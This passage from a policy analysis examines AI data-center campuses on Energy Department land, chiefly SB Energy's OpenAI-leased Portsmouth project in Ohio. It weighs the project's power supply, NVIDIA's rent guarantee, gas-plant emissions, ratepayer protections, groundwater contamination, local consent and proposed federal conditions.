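A surplus is therefore possible once the gas plants open, but only if they run at high output and the campus draws much less than its maximum power. If the campus uses all the power it has reserved, the region would probably supply some of it.

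The batteries could still help the grid, because the partners plan to use them to reduce the campus's draw when local demand is highest. They have not announced how many hours the batteries could run at full output, which matters as much as their power. If they could run for four hours, they would hold 10.4 gigawatt-hours, enough to run the entire campus for almost six hours. But recharging them from the gas plants' 200 megawatts of spare output would take more than two days, so on most days they would have to charge partly from the grid.

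Timing is a bigger problem for DOE's claim. The data center could open in 2028 and the gas plants no earlier than 2032, so the project could run for four years without generating its own power. Brookfield promises that NextEra will add generation in stages to meet the campus's growing needs, but the partners' schedule lists only batteries before 2032.

Big Rivers could not easily fill the gap. It has 1,114 megawatts of capacity, including power it buys under contract, and already serves more than 120,000 homes, farms and businesses. If half the campus opened before the gas plants, that half would need 900 megawatts, about four-fifths of the cooperative's capacity. Big Rivers or NextEra would have to buy that power elsewhere or build plants sooner, and the agreement before the Kentucky commission would have to specify who pays.

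## Who bears the cost and risk: the Portsmouth project in Ohio and its critics

The campus planned at Portsmouth, in Pike County, Ohio, would be more than five times the size of the one at Paducah. The site is another closed uranium enrichment plant, a couple of miles south of the village of Piketon. DOE included it on the April 2025 list of 16 sites but did not select it that July. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced a data center there as part of a trade deal with Japan, and officials broke ground on March 20.

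The developer is SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. It plans 10 gigawatts of data centers, which could use as much electricity as eight million homes, and 10 gigawatts of new power generation. At least 9.2 gigawatts of that generation would come from natural gas plants with $33.3 billion in Japanese funding, according to a Department of Energy fact sheet (2026).

In August, OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. The campus's other 2 gigawatts would presumably go to cooling and electrical losses, so OpenAI appears to have taken the whole campus. The lease lasts 20 years, as stated by OpenAI (2026), by NVIDIA (2026) in a joint release with SB Energy, and by SB Energy's law firm in Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee*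 incorrectly gave the length as 10 years. OpenAI starts paying for each part only when SB Energy finishes it, and construction should last until 2032, so the last payments could fall in 2052.

### A federal project mostly on private land

In March, officials presented the campus as a new use for the old plant, but SB Energy's permit filings place it next to the plant. The company's *Application for Section 401 Water Quality Certification* (2026), sent to the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency (Ohio EPA) in May, describes a 10-gigawatt complex on about 1,016 acres of private land. In *Portsmouth Data Center*, its request to join the FAST-41 permitting program, the company put the site at about 2,700 acres, all private, and did not ask for help with DOE permits.

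This is partly because SB Energy filed for the state and federal permission it needs to fill streams and wetlands on those parcels. It has said that the application does not cover other parts of the campus. *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) reports that the company said it would build on both private and DOE land but had not settled the layout. By the time it filed to sell shares to the public, though, it expected to put a substantial majority of the buildings outside DOE property, according to *Beyond the PORTS Fence*, by the local reporter Salley (2026).

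SB Energy has not explained why. The cleanup is a likely reason. It will continue into the next decade, and Forster could not establish how much of the DOE site was ready to build on. Farmland next door needs no decontamination, and a company can buy it without waiting for a federal lease. DOE was still working on the Portsmouth lease in August, five months after the groundbreaking.

Although the project is on private land, it still needs a federal review under NEPA because it requires a wetlands permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. In late September the federal Permitting Council reported that this permit would be late because SB Energy had redrawn the project to avoid a cultural site. The company has since cut the area in its application to less than 500 acres, according to *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026). SB Energy still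 plans 10 gigawatts in the county. In November it was starting to grade a limited area and expected to begin building the first 800 megawatts by the end of the year.

The largest project in DOE's program may therefore need fairly little DOE land. Federal help with power and permits seems to matter more.

### What the public contributes

DOE has not announced the rent for the federal land or the length of the ground lease, so outsiders cannot judge whether SB Energy will pay market value, as Biden's order would have required. SB Energy has also promised to pay for faster cleanup of the site. That could be worth a great deal, since the full cleanup costs billions of dollars, but DOE has not said how much the company will contribute.

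SB Energy would owe no property tax on land that DOE owns, so the move to private land helps local schools and services unless officials grant a tax break there. OpenAI expects the project to produce "hundreds of millions of dollars" in state and local taxes over its lifetime. NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that the company could earn $150 billion to $200 billion from each generation of chips in the first 4.25 gigawatts. Even $900 million in taxes would be less than 1% of that amount.

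The biggest public contribution is to the gas plants. SB Energy told the Permitting Council that it expected no federal financing for the data centers, but that the Commerce Department had awarded funding to the plants under the trade deal. The money is Japanese, but Japan promised to invest $550 billion across the United States, and Commerce has assigned about 6% of it to power plants that will mainly serve one company.

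The government may also end up owning the plants. Latitude Media (2026), an energy news outlet, reports that it will, and quotes SB Energy's share prospectus: "we do not expect to own or operate the gas-fired generation facilities". DOE said in March that SB Energy would build the plants, but a separate SoftBank affiliate is developing them. When SB Energy filed the prospectus, around the start of September, nobody had financed the plants or signed contracts for them.

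If the government owns the plants and the campus closes early, taxpayers would own 9.2 gigawatts of generation without its main customer. The plants would still have value because the regional grid is short of power. But the government would have to sell their power at market prices, and the new lines would have to be able to carry it to other buyers.

### If OpenAI stops paying

SB Energy began in 2019 as a renewable energy developer and had not opened a data center by June 2026. It took in $138.7 million in the first half of that year but had $439 billion in future business under contract. The company warns investors in its prospectus that it is "substantially dependent on OpenAI", SiliconANGLE reported.

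Lenders want more security than that, so NVIDIA agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's obligations on the first 4.25 gigawatts, up to a total of $105 billion. It had earlier considered a guarantee of roughly $250 billion, according to Fortune (2026). NVIDIA may extend its support to the remaining 3.75 gigawatts but does not have to.

State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) explains the terms from NVIDIA's securities filing. The guarantee applies if OpenAI fails to pay or becomes insolvent and defaults. Each lease has a guaranteed minimum value, and NVIDIA pays the difference if a replacement tenant or a sale brings in less. For example, if the minimum for one building were $6 billion and a new lease were worth $4 billion, NVIDIA would owe $2 billion. OpenAI has promised to reimburse NVIDIA for anything it pays, but that promise is worth little if OpenAI is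 bankrupt.

Critics call the project's financing circular. NVIDIA is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and guaranteeing the rent of OpenAI, which will fill the buildings with NVIDIA chips. OpenAI holds rights to buy SB Energy shares that SiliconANGLE values at $5.5 billion. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that the deal is not circular because OpenAI will pay the lease. NVIDIA also argues that many other companies could use the same equipment if OpenAI left.

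That second argument is reasonable if one customer runs into ordinary business trouble. It is weaker in an industry-wide slump, as State of AI points out, because any conditions that bankrupted OpenAI would probably also leave few companies wanting 4 gigawatts of computers in rural Ohio.

NVIDIA made the guarantee to SB Energy, so it protects SB Energy and its lenders. It does not directly protect Pike County, which would lose jobs and tax revenue, or DOE, which could be left to clear the site.

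### Emissions and electricity bills

The main environmental objection is to the gas plants. A modern gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If the project's 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants ran at 80% of capacity on average, they would emit about 26 million tonnes a year, more than the emissions of five million American cars. Biden's order would have ruled out the plants unless they captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide, and DOE's fact sheet does not mention carbon capture. The best defense is the Institute for Progress's argument that gas has to supply much of AI's electricity in the near term. That would justify building gas plants now, but they may still be running decades later.

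On bills, the administration relies on its Ratepayer Protection Pledge. As DOE applies the pledge to Portsmouth, SB Energy has to do five things:

- build, bring or buy new power;
- pay for the lines that deliver it;
- pay for both even if the campus uses less power than planned;
- cut its use, or send backup power to the local grid, in emergencies;
- create local jobs.

The second item covers $4.2 billion of work with the utility AEP Ohio, including new 765-kilovolt lines and four substations. AEP's chief executive, Bill Fehrman, said in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) that the partnership would pay for the work "without increasing customer rates".

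The promise to pay regardless of use is the most valuable one for ratepayers. If AEP Ohio builds all the lines and OpenAI fills only half the campus, SB Energy still owes the full amount. Without the promise, the utility could ask its other customers to cover the unused half. But in March DOE said only that the two companies *will* agree on a special rate, and SB Energy can honor the promise only while it has the money. A utility can reduce that risk by demanding a deposit or a guarantee from the parent company, but DOE announced neither.

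The pledge also does not fully protect other customers in the early years. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts to open in 2028, largely using AEP's existing infrastructure, with new power plants needed only for later phases. Until those plants open, the campus will buy about as much power as 640,000 homes use from a regional market where supply is already tight. Extra demand brings more expensive plants into use, which raises the wholesale price for everyone. Other customers may therefore pay more even if SB Energy pays its own bill and the cost of every new wire.

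As at Paducah, DOE promises that surplus power will push prices down, but the plan again leaves little surplus because it pairs 10 gigawatts of generation with a 10-gigawatt campus. If the plants were available 90% of the time, they would supply 9 gigawatts on average. The campus would need another gigawatt from the grid if it ran at full power, and would leave a gigawatt to sell if it ran at 80%. The state records that Salley reviewed in October describe only a 33-mile pipeline and one gas plant of up to 1.77 gigawatts, less than a fifth of the gas power DOE announced.

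### Cooling water and contaminated groundwater

Many data centers cool their computers by evaporating water in towers, which need constant refilling. OpenAI says Portsmouth will use a closed loop instead. Liquid in sealed pipes carries heat away from the computers, fans blow air over the pipes to cool the liquid, and the liquid circulates again. OpenAI expects that once the loop is filled, the data center will use about as much water as an office building with the same number of people.

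This is a good answer to the usual complaint about data centers, although air cooling generally takes more electricity. OpenAI has promised to publish expected water use once the design is final. Its comparison with an office covers only the data center, not the gas plants, and some types of gas plant use a lot of water.

Portsmouth also has contaminated groundwater, a problem that a closed loop does not solve. DOE is still treating the groundwater under the old plant for trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent. On November 20, 2026, Ohio EPA warned in its comments on SB Energy's application that "any pumping of groundwater near the facility could pull the plumes off-site". Salley (2026) reported the warning from the state's permit file in *‘Any pumping could pull the plumes off-site’*.

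Pumping lowers the water level around a well, so surrounding groundwater flows toward it and can carry the solvent along. A builder may need to pump even if the finished campus uses no groundwater, for example to keep a deep excavation dry. The state should therefore settle where and how SB Energy may pump before heavy construction starts, though the warning does not mean that the plumes have moved.

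Someone also has to keep monitoring the plumes. Four days after Ohio EPA's warning, DOE told a sister company of the developer that DOE's air monitors and six of its groundwater monitoring wells were now on land the developer had bought. Unless the owner lets them stay, DOE will remove them or abandon them in the ground. The owner may well agree, but DOE would have been in a stronger position if it had secured access before the sale.

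Groundwater is also a concern at Idaho National Laboratory, which lies above the Eastern Snake River Plain Aquifer. The aquifer supplies drinking water and irrigation to much of southern Idaho. Any lease there should control pumping, spills, and the amount of water used for cooling.

### How much say local people have

DOE land appeals to developers partly because local opponents have less power over it. NOTUS's news story *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land* reports that sites already polluted by nuclear work also tend to face fewer environmental hurdles. People who have lived beside that pollution for decades can see this as using past pollution to justify more.

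On November 18, Pike County's commissioners approved a term sheet outlining a future agreement with SB Energy. Negotiators had finished it at 1:30 that morning, and the presiding commissioner said the board was seeing the whole document for the first time (Salley, 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*). The term sheet is not binding, and no money will change hands until both sides sign a final agreement.

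The county held a public comment session six days after the vote. Salley (2026) reported in *Do our lives not matter?* that residents spoke for more than three and a half hours, at up to three minutes each, about contaminated land, relatives who had died of cancer, letters from land buyers, water and noise. Vina Colley, who has campaigned over the plant's contamination for more than forty years, recorded the meeting.

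John Oberle, a lawyer for the county, told residents that "nothing has been decided." He said the outreach had included more than 28,000 postcards and 25 open houses. He expected 25,000 to 30,000 construction workers in a county of about 27,000 people. The term sheet is not binding, so the commissioners can still change it in response to what they heard. But they would have had a stronger claim to local consent if they had published it and listened to residents before voting.

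The benefits offered are modest for a project of this size. SB Energy and OpenAI have each promised $40 million for the community. OpenAI advertises a total of more than $160 million, but $84 million of that is credit for students across Ohio to use its own coding tool. OpenAI also expects the project to create 2,500 permanent jobs.

Elsewhere, local governments have tried to block data centers with moratoria, including in the two counties around Oak Ridge. Such moratoria would do little to stop a federal project, because local zoning generally does not apply to public infrastructure on federal land.

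Opponents can challenge a project at more points on Interior Department land, because the developer needs a right-of-way, which brings extra environmental evaluations and duties. In Nevada, where the federal approval of a data center near Boulder City is in dispute, national environmental groups and residents have turned to the law to try to stop construction on public land.

### A ban or strict conditions

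Representative Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, has introduced a bill to ban AI data centers from all land that the federal government owns or manages. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, also wants to keep federal land and water free of data centers and their supporting infrastructure.

A ban on private data centers on federal land would keep SB Energy off the old Portsmouth plant site, but most of the buildings would be on private land anyway. The gas plants, the higher demand for power and the pumping near the plumes could all remain, and the public would lose the rent.

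As a fallback, AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes that Congress set strict terms. The Portsmouth plan is a long way from meeting them:

| AI Now's condition | The Portsmouth plan |
|---|---|
| Public ownership, and use for public research | SB Energy owns the data centers and leases them to OpenAI |
| State and local approval if the project draws on their resources, with a right to refuse | State water permits and a nonbinding county term sheet |
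| Renewable power at every hour, with no oil, gas or nuclear | At least 9.2 gigawatts of gas |
| A payment equal to the full taxes lost | No property tax on the DOE land |
| Monthly public reporting | A yearly report from OpenAI |

The first condition would exclude every private project in DOE's program, so it is close to a ban in practice. The power rule is stricter than Biden's and would block the reactors DOE hopes to see at several of its sites. The last two conditions are far easier to meet. A company that can fill a campus with $150 billion of chips can afford to replace the county's lost taxes and publish its water and power use every month, and DOE could write both duties into any lease it hasn't yet signed.
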